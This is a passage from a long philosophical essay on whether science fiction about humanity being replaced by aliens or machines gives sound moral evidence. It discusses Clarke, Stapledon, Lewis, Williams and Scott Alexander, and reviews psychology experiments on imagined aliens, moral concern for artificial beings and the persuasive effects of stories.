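De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, argue that short examples leave people too detached to appreciate what a decision involves. They compare the trolley problem with an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. Robots called Cylons catch up with a fleet of human survivors every 33 minutes, and the fleet's leaders suspect the Cylons are tracking one of the passenger ships. The leaders have the ship destroyed, with 1,345 passengers listed aboard. The pursuit ends and 47,973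 people survive, but the president writes the ship's name on a piece of paper and keeps it on her desk.

The episode also illustrates Currie's worry. In the original script, the pilots who destroy the ship see people inside. The network objected, and the finished version shows only ambiguous movement behind the portholes, so the Cylons may already have taken the passengers off. The cut changes the moral question from whether to kill 1,345 people to whether to risk killing them, though the network presumably objected for reasons unrelated to moral philosophy.

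*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) argues that such problems are much worse in fiction than in philosophers' examples. The philosopher Catherine Elgin compares novels to laboratory experiments because both single out a few features of the world. The paper replies that a novel, with its subplots, symbols and emotional language, is more like the untidy world outside the laboratory. A reader may find a good thought experiment in a novel, as a scientist may notice something in nature, but should then remove the extra details and test it again. For example, Ursula Le Guin's *The Matter of Seggri* describes a planet with sixteen adult women for every adult man, and anyone can ask how such a society would work without reading her characters' memoirs.

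De Smedt and De Cruz prefer adding details to removing them, but they also recommend comparing the bare case with the full one. The comparison works well for stories about replacement. In outline, Butler's *Lilith's Brood* is about kind aliens who rescue the survivors of a nuclear war and start families with them. Many people who like that outline will change their minds when they learn that an alien makes Lilith pregnant without asking her. This detail is relevant because it would count against the aliens in any version of the story.

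### Kracher's two conditions

Kracher sets two conditions for drawing moral conclusions from a story about aliens. The story must be detailed enough for readers to understand the circumstances in which the aliens make their choices, and the aliens' lives must be possible, or very nearly possible, in our universe.

He connects these conditions with two limits on imagination. "Haldane's limit" is that people do not, and perhaps cannot, imagine everything that is possible. He takes it from Lewis's critic Haldane, who said that the universe may be "queerer than we *can* suppose". "Loos's limit", from the parable of the professor and the saddler, is that people readily imagine things that are impossible or useless. Checking whether an alien could exist guards against Loos's limit, but nothing guards against Haldane's, because a story can meet both conditions and still be nothing like the successor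 that arrives.

Kracher asks for detail because invented aliens "obligingly implement the philosophical position of whoever invents them". The aliens in Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) can do practically anything and are perfectly rational and kind. Kracher says they have many attributes of the god Sagan didn't believe in. A fuller story gives readers more chances to notice the author's mistakes. They can ask how Klingons survived long enough to build starships if they so love fighting. *Star Trek*'s writers answer that ritual and a strict code of honour keep Klingon violence in check, and Kracher considers this a thoughtful answer.

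Whether the aliens could exist matters only for some questions. Someone who asks whether it would be wrong to torture a creature made of crystal doesn't need to know whether crystals can come alive. But anyone who hopes that our successors will be free of greed assumes that such minds are possible, and an impossible alien doesn't support that assumption. Kracher himself allows that impossible aliens may have some legitimate uses in moral argument.

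### Lewis's unfallen aliens

Kracher's main example is C. S. Lewis, who believed that evil entered human life from outside, at the Fall. In *Out of the Silent Planet* and *Perelandra* (1943), Lewis imagines intelligent creatures who never fell. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham had suggested that God might have made sinless beings on other worlds, but Ockham apparently said nothing about what their lives would be like. Late in his life, Lewis still thought that such creatures might really exist, so Kracher thinks it fair to ask whether they could.

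In *Perelandra*, the hero, Ransom, eats a delicious fruit on Venus. He is no longer hungry, but he wants another for the pleasure of it. His conscience tells him not to, and he wonders whether this "itch for repetition" might be the root of all evil. Lewis's unfallen creatures don't have the itch, so they enjoy good things when they happen and then let them go.

Kracher replies that wanting more than enough can't be a fault introduced into an innocent nature. Life tends to spread until it runs short of food or space. Because food supplies vary, evolution favours hoarding in animals that can store food, such as squirrels. Reason also evolved slowly, so no species could have leapt from animal life to complete self-command. Lewis's creatures would need more than self-command, since going without doesn't even frustrate them. Kracher concludes that Lewis's idea of evil as external to the world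 is untenable.

This is a good objection to creatures who never felt greed, but a weaker one to creatures who got rid of it. Stapledon's Third Men redesign living things, and a species with their skills could remove its own greed without waiting for natural selection. Lewis's Martians might therefore be possible as the descendants of people who had altered themselves. But they would make a very different parable, because someone must have decided which desires to remove, and Yudkowsky's Superhappies show how alarming those decisions could be even when the person making them is kind.

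### The Overmind and the cosmic mind

Clarke's Overmind meets neither condition. Readers know almost nothing about its choices, because Karellen has only a theory of what it is doing. LitCharts' student summary, *chapter 20*, describes it as a non-physical consciousness, and the essay *Clarke's Utopian Vision* places it "beyond the physical realities of this universe". Nobody knows how such a thing could exist or how children could join it.

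The universe may contain minds beyond our imagination, as an admirer of the Overmind might argue from Haldane's limit. But Haldane's remark gives no reason to expect one kind of mind over another, and some of these minds might treat children as food.

*Childhood's End* is a much better thought experiment about the parents than about what their children's transformation achieves, which readers have hardly any way to judge. Clarke describes George and Jean Greggson's home, their worries and the few choices left to them. These details, and the resemblance to real parents who lose children to causes they can't understand or prevent, let readers judge how much the Greggsons lose.

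Stapledon had a rule similar to Kracher's. In the preface to *Last and First Men*, he says that anyone who imagines the future must keep their imagination "strictly disciplined" and within the bounds of possibility. He means the bounds set by the culture of the time, so his rule is about what educated readers can take seriously rather than what could exist. He consulted scientists in Liverpool but asked readers not to blame them for his "many deliberate extravagances".

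The peoples of *Star Maker* do fairly well by both of Kracher's standards. They evolve "in a Darwinian manner", as HiLobrow's *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (7)* (2016) notes, and Stapledon describes their histories in enough detail for readers to criticise what they do. The telepathy that joins them is much less plausible. Light takes about a hundred thousand years to cross our galaxy, so a thought would take at least that long to cross a galactic mind that used any known kind of signal. Such a mind might be possible, but its members could hardly enjoy the close companionship that makes Stapledon's galaxy attractive. The brutal Martian group mind, which runs on radio, comes nearest of his group minds to meeting the possibility condition.

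Details in Stapledon's story sometimes count against the minds he admires. According to SciFi Mind's *Olaf Stapledon's Star Maker*, the galactic society takes dying stars apart for energy and moves others. Some stars then explode and destroy the worlds around them, and the society realises that stars are alive. Conscious stars are hardly possible, but the mistake is familiar. The wisest society in the galaxy used conscious beings as fuel because they were too strange for it to recognise as conscious, much as the Martians did with humans.

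Stapledon says much less about the choices of the cosmic mind itself, which is awake only briefly and spends that time looking for its maker. A reader who approves of this mind does so mostly because they approve of the societies that formed it.

### Scott Alexander's alien fleet

In all these stories, the reader's opinion of the successors is mixed up with his opinion of how they take over. Short cases can separate the two. Scott Alexander describes one in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The essay first discusses a quarrel in which Larry Page, a founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital minds. Alexander can then imagine machine successors he would find acceptable. They would be conscious and preferably separate individuals, with political squabbles, monuments to great robots of the past, and art that was beautiful even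 if humans couldn't follow it. But he says something would still bother him even if he got all of this.

Alexander imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet heading for Earth. They translate some of its messages and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are far more advanced than humans, and they presumably have consciousness, individuality, hopes and dreams. Humans might still beat them with a method from science fiction, such as microbes or a computer virus. Alexander asks whether humans should use one if they can, and bets that even Page would say yes.

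He doubts that this answer is speciesist, since it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He thinks rights to life, liberty and property override comparisons of merit. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not use force.

The alien fleet is a good reply to the argument that people should let a civilisation have the Earth because it would be wonderful. A reader can greatly admire the aliens' art and still fight them. But his decision to fight doesn't show that he objects only to the killing. The attack also lowers Alexander's opinion of the aliens, since he adds that if they want to kill humanity, they are "not as superior to us as they think". The reader may fight because he thinks killing is wrong whatever comes of it, or because he thinks killers would make a bad future. He is also one of the intended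 victims, so he may just want to live, or may be loyal to his own species.

Changing one thing at a time helps to tell these reasons apart. Suppose the fleet is heading for another species' planet, far from Earth. A reader who still objects isn't doing so out of fear for himself or loyalty to humans. Stapledon's travellers made this kind of judgment when they sided with the natives against the mad empires. Now suppose the fleet reaches Earth and finds that humans died out naturally long ago. A reader who is glad that somebody is there to enjoy the planet objected mainly to the attack. If he is still uneasy because the aliens had been willing to attack, his objection was at least partly to the aliens themselves.

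Alexander's appeal to rights also needs another step. The microbes would kill everyone in the fleet, and by his own description its members are probably conscious individuals with lives they care about. So someone who would use the microbes can't think killing such beings is always wrong. That person must think attackers lose some of their protection, and would need a further argument for killing any children aboard.

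### Williams's benevolent visitors

Bernard Williams thought invasions were a case that was too easy. In *The Human Prejudice*, the essay Grau defends, he calls the film *Independence Day* puerile and says that if aliens proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Williams considers aliens who come to help, in ways people recognise as help, just as easy a case. He complains that films simplify the choice further by making hostile aliens slimy or metallic and friendly ones furry or cute.

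Williams then describes visitors who would be harder to deal with. One group is horrible to look at, with faces that seethe with what seem to be worms. They turn out to be benevolent and want only to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher might say that their kindness is morally important and their looks are not. Williams asks what we should say if they also aimed, quite peacefully, to make the whole world more disgusting by our standards. Someone might fully accept that they were kind and still refuse to live with them because he couldn't bear the life they were offering.

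Williams imagines another group of aliens, who are reasonably good-looking and have long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence or pride in one's species causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their other peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters appealing to loyalty to humanity. The Overlords in *Childhood's End* are much like these aliens, but they change people's circumstances and leave their minds largely alone.

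In Williams's last case, benevolent and fair-minded aliens decide that human prejudices are beyond reform and that humans must be "removed". Williams argues that people who have promised to give up every merely human preference might have to agree with them, and couldn't be sure that any hesitation wasn't another prejudice. He says the only question left then is "Which side are you on?" He doesn't claim that such aliens would really decide that humans must be removed.

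According to Grau, the philosopher Peter Singer answers that he is on "the side that does what is right", though he finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would see no alternative to removing humanity. Savulescu says self-interest might justify resistance. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people who reject loyalty to their species could give a moral reason to resist.

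Williams meant these cases to bring out loyalty, but both give people other reasons to resist. The managers don't ask anyone's permission, and people would object to that even if the managers were human. They also get rid of more than prejudice, so a resister may think the peaceful future they offer has lost something valuable. In the last case, Williams doesn't say whether "removed" means killed, sterilised or sent elsewhere. If it means killed, Alexander's argument about rights applies, and that argument doesn't depend on loyalty. A reader may also refuse to believe that fair-minded aliens would remove humans.

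The last row of the table describes a case that isolates loyalty. In it, nobody dies early, everyone understands and accepts the offer, and the aliens' future is at least as good as the human one.

| Case | What the reader's answer mainly depends on | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's welcome machines | Value of the future | Affection for human-like characters |
| The fleet attacks Earth | Wrong of killing | Fear, loyalty, or a low opinion of killers |
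| The fleet attacks another species | Wrong of killing | A low opinion of killers |
| The fleet finds Earth empty | Value of the future | Distrust of what the aliens had planned |
| Williams's disgusting neighbours | Whether people could bear the shared life | Loyalty to human tastes |
| Williams's managers | Loyalty to human ways | Lack of consent, or the value of what people lose |
| Williams's removers | Loyalty to the species | Wrong of killing, or disbelief in the aliens' fairness |
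| Humans all freely agree to have no children and leave the Earth to aliens whose future is at least as good | Loyalty to the species | Doubt that everyone would really agree |

Someone who feels no regret in the last case has little loyalty to the species as such. He could still reject the Overmind or the Oankali, because they don't wait for people to agree. Asking the question can show whether someone would regret the end of humanity, but not whether that regret would be reasonable.

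### Gomel and the ethics of transformation

Williams and Alexander judge the visitors by values that people already hold, but the literary scholar Elana Gomel thinks that meeting an alien should change those values. She argues in *Science Fiction, Alien Encounters and the Ethics of Posthumanism* (2014) that people fall back too often on "the rhetoric of the Golden Rule, empathy and human rights". She calls the outlook behind this rhetoric humanism, and says that it "went bankrupt in Auschwitz and the Gulag". The publisher describes her alternative as an ethics of transformation, in which an encounter with the Other remakes the human subject. She writes in one chapter, *The Human Trinity*, that, reflected in alien eyes, "we will become other than human".

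Gomel is right that empathy is a poor test of an alien, since it would exclude a creature whose good had no human counterpart and admit a skilled imitator. Her essay *Chickens in Space* gives an example from Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *Footfall* (1985). The invaders have tusks and trunks, but they agonise over broken relationships and bad bosses. Sympathising with them gives readers no practice at judging anything strange. She prefers Watts's *Blindsight* and Clarke's *Childhood's End*, whose explanations of why aliens would bother with Earth she calls "mind-blowing".

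Even if empathy is a poor test, transformation isn't necessarily a better one. People whose values have changed will usually approve of the change, because they judge it by their new values. Williams's managers would remake people thoroughly enough to satisfy Gomel, and those people might well thank them afterwards. A man who had learned from a story to enjoy cruelty might be just as grateful to its author. So anyone who calls a change of values an improvement needs a reason other than the approval of the people changed, and so does Stapledon in hoping to teach his readers new values.

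Sometimes a story changes people's moral views for the better by a standard they already accepted. When the miners in *Star Trek* learn that the round stones they have been smashing are eggs, they change their minds, and they can explain why to someone who hasn't. He already thinks it wrong to destroy a mother's young, so he only needs to learn that the stones are eggs. Stories can also do this by exposing an inconsistency in people's views or drawing attention to a victim they had overlooked.

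Gomel's charge against humanism relies on such a standard. Auschwitz and the Gulag are evidence of moral failure only because their victims mattered, which is what humanists mean by human rights. She can fairly say that humanism failed by its own standard, but that is no reason to abandon the standard. The people who ran the camps did not respect human rights. The editor of Bewildering Stories, the web magazine that published an extract from her book, also asks why anyone had to wait until the twentieth century for counter-examples.

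Gomel could reply that this asks too much of science fiction. She says that it doesn't have to supply a positive ethics, and that its task is to expose the "inadequacies, lies, and evasions" of humanism. When she asks herself whether she would discard the Declaration of Human Rights, she answers, "No, not necessarily." Her view of what novels are for is reasonable, but losing confidence in old values doesn't give a reader better ones. If a novel leaves him content for humanity to disappear, he still needs a reason to think he has learned something.

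It would be too strict to demand that a person understand the reason for a change in his values before he changes. Some people can't see what is good about difficult music until they have listened to a lot of it, but they can still remember how it first sounded and say what they were missing. A reader of *Childhood's End* can similarly put the book down and compare what he thinks now with what he thought before. Jeff Greggson can't, because once he has joined the other children there is no longer a Jeff to remember what he used to care about.

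## Experiments on how people imagine aliens and extend moral concern

The inflation argument assumes that people who invent aliens tend to give them human minds, and that readers approve of those aliens because of their human traits. Psychologists have tested similar claims, though not these exact ones. They have asked students to draw creatures for distant planets, and asked volunteers which aliens or robots it would be worse to harm.

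### Drawing animals for other planets

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward reported experiments in which he asked people to invent animals for a distant planet. Most of the creatures resembled animals on Earth. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work* quotes a line saying that they typically had "bilateral symmetry, sensory receptors, and appendages", meaning matching left and right halves, eyes or other sense organs, and limbs. Ward called this tendency structured imagination because what people already know structures their new ideas. He also found it in the work of science fiction authors.

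In a later version of the task, 71 students drew an animal from a planet very different from Earth and wrote down what influenced them. Ninety-nine per cent of the animals had a familiar sense organ, 97 per cent had a familiar kind of limb and 91 per cent were symmetrical. Forty-five students said they had started from one or more particular Earth animals, and judges rated their drawings as less original than the other students' (3.18 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Fewer than a fifth mentioned science fiction or other such influences, so most were not simply copying films.

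The students mostly based their alien creatures on the animals that come to mind first when people list animals, such as cats and dogs. The exception was humans, who were the most common model. Twelve students used them, although only one of 30 other students included humans when each listed twenty animals.

People also add features that fit the ones they have been given. *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999) describes an experiment by Ward in which participants who were told that their creature had feathers also gave it a beak. Participants asked to draw an intelligent creature were much more likely than others to draw something humanoid, with clothes and belongings. In later research, students gave creatures a more human shape if they knew the creatures were intelligent, emotionally complex or equipped with opposable thumbs. So people who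 begin with a human-like mind tend to add a human-like body. Stapledon resisted this habit by giving his Martians the bodies of clouds.

### Attempts to get stranger creatures

Asking people to be more imaginative has little effect. Ward told one group to go beyond their wildest imagination, and they still drew creatures with the features of Earth animals. *Task Demands and Generative Thinking* (Ward and Sifonis, 1997), a study of 105 students, found mostly the same features even when students had to make creatures "wildly different" from Earth animals. A more specific instruction worked better in an experiment on alien fruit. Among students given no special instructions, 66 per cent reported starting from a real fruit, compared with 62 per cent of those told to be as creative as possible and 48 per cent of those told not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth.

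Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, point out that a hybrid such as a mermaid combines several familiar things, which is a problem for the idea that people invent creatures by altering one familiar thing. But they argue that hybrids also follow rules, and describe five abstract patterns based on properties such as parts, symmetry and orientation in space.

The task may exaggerate how unimaginative people are. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the materials in these experiments point people towards familiar examples. The word "animal" probably does this, since a student who draws something with no limbs, mouth or front may worry that it won't count as one. To reduce this problem, the researchers showed people a set of abstract shapes and asked them to invent another of the same kind. The objection matters less for science fiction, because novelists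 also need readers to recognise their aliens as living things.

### Borrowed hostility

Marsh and colleagues came closest to studying how people imagine an alien's character. In their first experiment, 44 students had twenty minutes to draw new creatures for an uninhabited planet. Of these students, 23 first saw three example creatures, each with fangs, spikes and a weapon, and were told not to copy any aspect of them. The researchers counted three hostile features that were not in the examples: horns, claws and protective coverings such as armour. Students who had seen the examples included an average of 12 per cent of these features, compared with 3 per cent for the rest.

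Few students noticed the influence. Of the 142 who saw the hostile examples across the three experiments, only four mentioned hostility and could name at least one feature the examples shared.

In the second experiment, some students saw no creatures beforehand but unscrambled sentences about hostile behaviour. They included 18 per cent of the possible hostile features, compared with 5 per cent for students who had unscrambled neutral sentences. In the third, students who unscrambled hostile sentences and then saw harmless creatures included only 4 per cent. (Psychologists have had trouble replicating other effects of this sentence task, so the results from the example creatures are safer.)

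These experiments suggest how one author's aliens could shape another's without any copying. A writer who grew up on stories about wise, gentle elders might make his own aliens gentle in new ways and believe the idea was entirely his own. But Marsh and colleagues counted horns and claws. They did not ask what the creatures wanted or how they treated one another, and a horned creature might be as considerate as Clarke's Overlords.

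Ward's experiments do not directly test the inflation argument either. They show that imagined bodies stay familiar, but they did not measure imagined values. Those may well stay familiar too, since people know far more about human motives than about any others. But bodies and values can vary independently, as Stapledon's cloud-bodied zealots show. To test whether imagined values stay familiar, researchers would have to ask people what their creatures love, fear and punish, and have judges score the answers as Ward's judges scored eyes and limbs.

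The familiar features in students' drawings of aliens may not be mistakes. Symmetry, for example, might be a sensible guess about animals on other planets, and the drawings can't show whether it is.

### When people see human minds in other things

Readers can give an alien human traits that the author never wrote. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose three factors that affect when people are likely to do this. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to apply. People know a great deal about humans, so they apply that knowledge to other things until they have something better. The second is the wish to explain and predict what a thing will do. The third is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more inclined to find a companion in a machine or a pet.

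All of these affect Kelvin in *Solaris*, who is isolated and badly wants to explain an ocean he has no good theory of. The account also fits Yudkowsky's description of empathic inference, but adds that people do it more in some circumstances than in others. If the account is right, good information should weaken the habit. Readers of *The Invincible*, who learn how the metal flies work, have less need to imagine what a fly feels.

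People also differ in this habit, and the difference can matter more than the thing's appearance. For *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) asked 519 people to imagine that the manufacturer of their home robot had found a defect and wanted them to reset it, erasing its memories. The robot begs them not to, reminding them of their time together. Everyone read the same story, but they saw different pictures of the robot, whose face was male or female and fully human, ambiguous or plainly mechanical.

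The robot's face made no clear difference to whether people would reset it. People's general tendency to see minds in things, measured with questions such as how conscious the ocean is, did make a difference, but it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation that the other measures left unexplained. People with more empathy expected to feel worse about the reset but were no less willing to do it.

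Hromatko and colleagues caution that still pictures are a poor substitute for meeting a robot. The robot's pleading may also have influenced participants so much that its face made little further difference. Participants filled in the questionnaire after reading the story, so the story may have affected their answers.

### Traits that earn moral concern

Invented species are useful in experiments because participants have no history with them. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals’ Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) told 59 Americans about "trablans", plant-eating animals that live in groups on another planet. Half the participants read that trablans were intelligent and inquisitive and used tools, and the others read that they were neither intelligent nor inquisitive. In the story, a scientist at an outpost suggests hunting them to make the food supplies last longer.

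Of those who read about clever trablans, 93.5 per cent voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7 per cent of those who read about stupid ones. Readers rated the moral standing of the clever trablans at 5.17 on average on a seven-point scale, and that of the stupid ones at 3.73, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. Intelligence does not explain all of this difference, because the clever trablans were also curious, and people tend to like curiosity.

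In a second experiment, Piazza and Loughnan varied the intelligence of trablans, tapirs and pigs. British meat-eaters gave intelligent trablans and tapirs more moral standing than stupid ones, but did not do so for pigs, which they ate. In a third experiment, people predicted that learning how intelligent pigs are would produce a lot of concern, but people who learned it showed little. These results suggest that readers who admire an intelligent alien in a supersession story might give its intelligence less weight if their own interests conflicted with the alien's.

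In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues tested the effects of physical resemblance and signs of a mind separately. In the first of their three experiments, 50 people read about eight pairs of alien species. The species in each pair differed in only one respect, such as appearance, biology or an ability that scientists treat as a sign of consciousness. Participants were then told that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that they could save only one group.

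The group with the extra ability, or the closer likeness to humans, always had ten members. The other group also began with ten, but after each participant it grew by one alien if that person had saved the first group and shrank by one if they had saved the second. If people cared only about numbers, the second group would be back at ten after ten participants. A larger group meant that people had been willing to let more aliens die to save the first.

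Aliens that could see fine differences in colour and link a flash of light to a later treat did best, with an average of 14.4 aliens in the opposing group by the end. The average was 13.6 both for aliens that planned ahead and for aliens with red blood and the same four DNA bases as humans. Appearance had almost no effect. When one species had left and right eyes and two hand-like limbs, and the other had upper and lower eyes and five such limbs, the count ended at exactly ten in four of the five chains of participants. Mazor and colleagues warn that the chains were too short for these figures to be used as exchange rates.

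People also rated the aliens with human-like biology as more conscious. Across all three experiments, with 652 participants, beliefs about consciousness partly explained why people valued biological likeness. What looks like prejudice in favour of creatures like us may therefore partly be a guess that they can feel, although DNA bases are weak evidence for that.

Social behaviour can matter more than any of this. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports the experiment with 1,163 Americans that *Alignment Is Not Enough* cites. Each participant saw thirteen pairs of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The researchers varied the beings' features at random so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

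| Feature, compared with a being that lacks it | Increase in how often people chose the being (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

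A human-like body mattered in this experiment, though it had no influence on the decision to reset a robot and almost none on whom to save from the fire. The contrast here was much greater, between a human-like body and no body at all. A robot-like body added 6.6 points, so the human shape itself added about nine more. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, which describes an experiment on whether people see a mind in a piece of moving jelly and hesitate to eat it, reports that earlier findings on robots' looks are also mixed.

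Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and give it the most concern only if it seems to mean well. The top result also depends on what a being judges to be right, but the descriptions specified only how far it acts on its judgements of right and wrong. Yudkowsky's Babyeaters act on their moral judgements to a great extent. Participants presumably imagined a being that shared their own morals, which is the kind of assumption the inflation claim is about.

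### Concern without approval

Participants in all these experiments judged whether to protect a creature from hunting, fire, harm or erasure, not whether it should inherit the Earth. Christiano feared that people would confuse the two questions. An essay in Nautilus describes a teacher who uses the film *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial* to make students question whether only humans can have rights. E.T. is homesick and kind to frogs, but the film gives viewers no reason to ask how his people would run the planet.

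A trait that raises concern for a creature may lower approval of its taking over. People felt more concern for artificial beings that acted without human control, but Ladak and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people felt worse about autonomous robots because the robots seemed to threaten jobs and human uniqueness. Piazza and Loughnan note that people judge an animal's moral standing partly by how dangerous it is. A trablan's intelligence protects it from hunters, but the same intelligence in a rival species would be a reason for alarm. Experiments on moral concern therefore make it plausible, but do not show, that people approve more of successors with human traits.

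### The missing experiment

To test the inflation claim, researchers would need to give everyone the same story of supersession and vary only how humanlike the successors' minds are. The plot should leave out killing, because killing would itself affect the answers. For example, a disease that nobody caused could end humanity, and another species could settle on the empty Earth ten thousand years later. Every version would have the same narrator, length and tone, and the newcomers would have the same strange bodies.

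In one version, the newcomers would mourn their dead, fall in love and wonder who had built the ruins. In the other, they would have equally rich feelings and equally good lives, but they would be moved by things with no human counterpart. Both versions would have to state that the newcomers are conscious, because Mazor and colleagues found that likeness changes what people believe about consciousness. A further version could make them skilful but unconscious, like the scramblers in *Blindsight*, to measure how much consciousness itself affects people's responses.

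The less human version would be hard to write. Ward's results suggest that its author would fall back on familiar patterns, so judges who did not know the experiment's purpose should check it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* distinguishes the features a designer gives a machine from the human qualities an observer reads into it. Researchers would likewise have to ask readers how human the newcomers seemed, since some would see grief and love wherever the text left room. Using several plots would guard against a result caused by a quirk of one story.

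The experiment could also test whether readers accept successors out of disgust with humans. Half the readers of each version would learn that the vanished humans had been cruel, and the other half that they had been decent. The explanations of approval discussed so far predict different results.

| Why readers approve | If the successors' minds are less human | If the vanished humans were more decent |
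|---|---|---|
| They like the successors' human traits | Approval falls | Little change |
| They are disgusted with humans | Little change | Approval falls |
| The story's tone reconciles them | Little change | Little change |

Readers should answer separate questions about whether it would be wrong to harm one of the newcomers, whether their future is a good one, and whether it would have been acceptable for them to replace living humans.

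The last question should be about a different species that readers know nothing about except that it might one day replace humanity. The story contains no evidence about that species, so the two groups should give the same answers on average. If readers of the more human version were more willing to be replaced by that species, the story would have influenced their judgement without giving them a reason to change it. This would be close to the error described in the inflation claim, though it would not show which group was nearer the truth.

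The experiment would need many readers. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs a number of readers equal to about 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as the one for the clever trablans would take 23 readers per group, but an effect of 0.2 would take 400. Testing whether human likeness matters less when the vanished humans were cruel would take more still. Even a well-run experiment that found no effect would be weak evidence about *Childhood's End*, because Clarke had a whole novel to make readers fond of Karellen and a short text has only a page or two.

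## Experiments and surveys on fiction's influence and on human extinction

The inflation claim assumes that a story can change what readers think about the real world, and that the change lasts after they finish reading. Psychologists have tested this with stories about crime, illness, immigrants and robots, but apparently never with a story about humanity being superseded. Others have asked people how bad human extinction would be.

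### Narrative transportation

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". The term comes from Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with parts of it, and returns somewhat changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, drew on this comparison to develop a questionnaire that measures transportation. Readers rate fifteen statements from 1 to 7, such as that they could easily picture the events, or that their minds wandered (which counts against absorption). Eleven statements apply to any story, and the other four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or places in the story they read.

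Green and Brock expected absorption in a story to change beliefs in three ways. Absorbed readers are less inclined to argue with the story. They may also feel almost as if they had lived through the events, and they grow attached to characters, whose experiences and opinions then influence them more. Such attachment could explain why Karellen's envy of the children makes readers of *Childhood's End* think better of the Overmind.

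In the first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death. The more absorbed half had a higher opinion of Katie and thought stabbings were more common than the other half did. They were also keener to restrict psychiatric patients, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. These students might have held such views already, so Green and Brock recorded the beliefs of another 50 students several weeks before they read the story. These beliefs did not predict who became absorbed. Better evidence comes from a later experiment with 258 people, in which instructions that made readers less absorbed also made their beliefs less consistent with the story.

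In the first experiment, some students read the story in newspaper columns, as a report from an Ohio daily, and others read it as a short story from a fiction magazine. The label made no difference to how absorbed they were and hardly any to their beliefs, even among those who remembered it correctly. Yudkowsky complained that people treat invented cases as if they had happened, and these readers seem to have done so. But stabbings do happen in shopping centres, so an invented one is still a fair reminder of something real. Hardly any readers of *Childhood's End* come to believe in the Overmind, so if the novel changes them, it probably changes a broader attitude, such as how much they mind the idea of humanity ending.

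In Green and Brock's first three experiments, readers who were more absorbed in the story were also more inclined to think that the world is unjust, a broad attitude that other readers had judged only loosely related to the story. This is a correlation, and the differences were small.

Researchers now think that readers are less completely absorbed in stories than Gerrig's image of the traveller suggests. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) reports that attention rises and falls with the suspense, and that one team found that more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. If a story contradicts their own experience, readers may stop being absorbed and start criticising it. This is unlikely to happen with Clarke's last chapters, because nobody has experience of being superseded. It is more likely with the chapters about the Greggsons, which any parent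 can compare with their own life.

### How large the changes are and how long they last

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combines 77 experiments on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts, with 24,380 participants in all. In 63 of them, researchers compared people who had seen or heard a story with people who had received no message or an unrelated one. On average, the stories moved people 0.24 standard deviations in the expected direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 59th percentile. Attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour all changed. Films and programmes made purely to entertain had about as much effect as those made to educate.

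Several details weaken this as evidence about ordinary reading and viewing. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the range of uncertainty included zero. When it was unclear which way a story should push people, Rahmani and colleagues counted a change in either direction as positive, so chance differences counted as persuasion and may have raised the average a little. An average can also hide opposite reactions. If half of Clarke's readers became more willing to accept supersession and half less willing, an experiment would find no average effect, though both Walton and her husband would say that the book had affected them.

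Earlier reviews reached different figures. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found that exposure to a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that agreed with it and 0.19 with attitudes that did. These correspond to somewhat more than a third of a standard deviation. For stories about health, Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) found a correlation of only 0.063. The effect was significant for audio and video but not for print, which is a problem for any claim about the influence of novels.

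The effects fade gradually. The average effect was 0.27 in experiments that measured people immediately after the story and 0.20 in those that measured them more than a day later. These were mostly different experiments with different stories, so the comparison is rough. When researchers followed the same people over time, the effect nearly always shrank, though it sometimes lasted more than a year.

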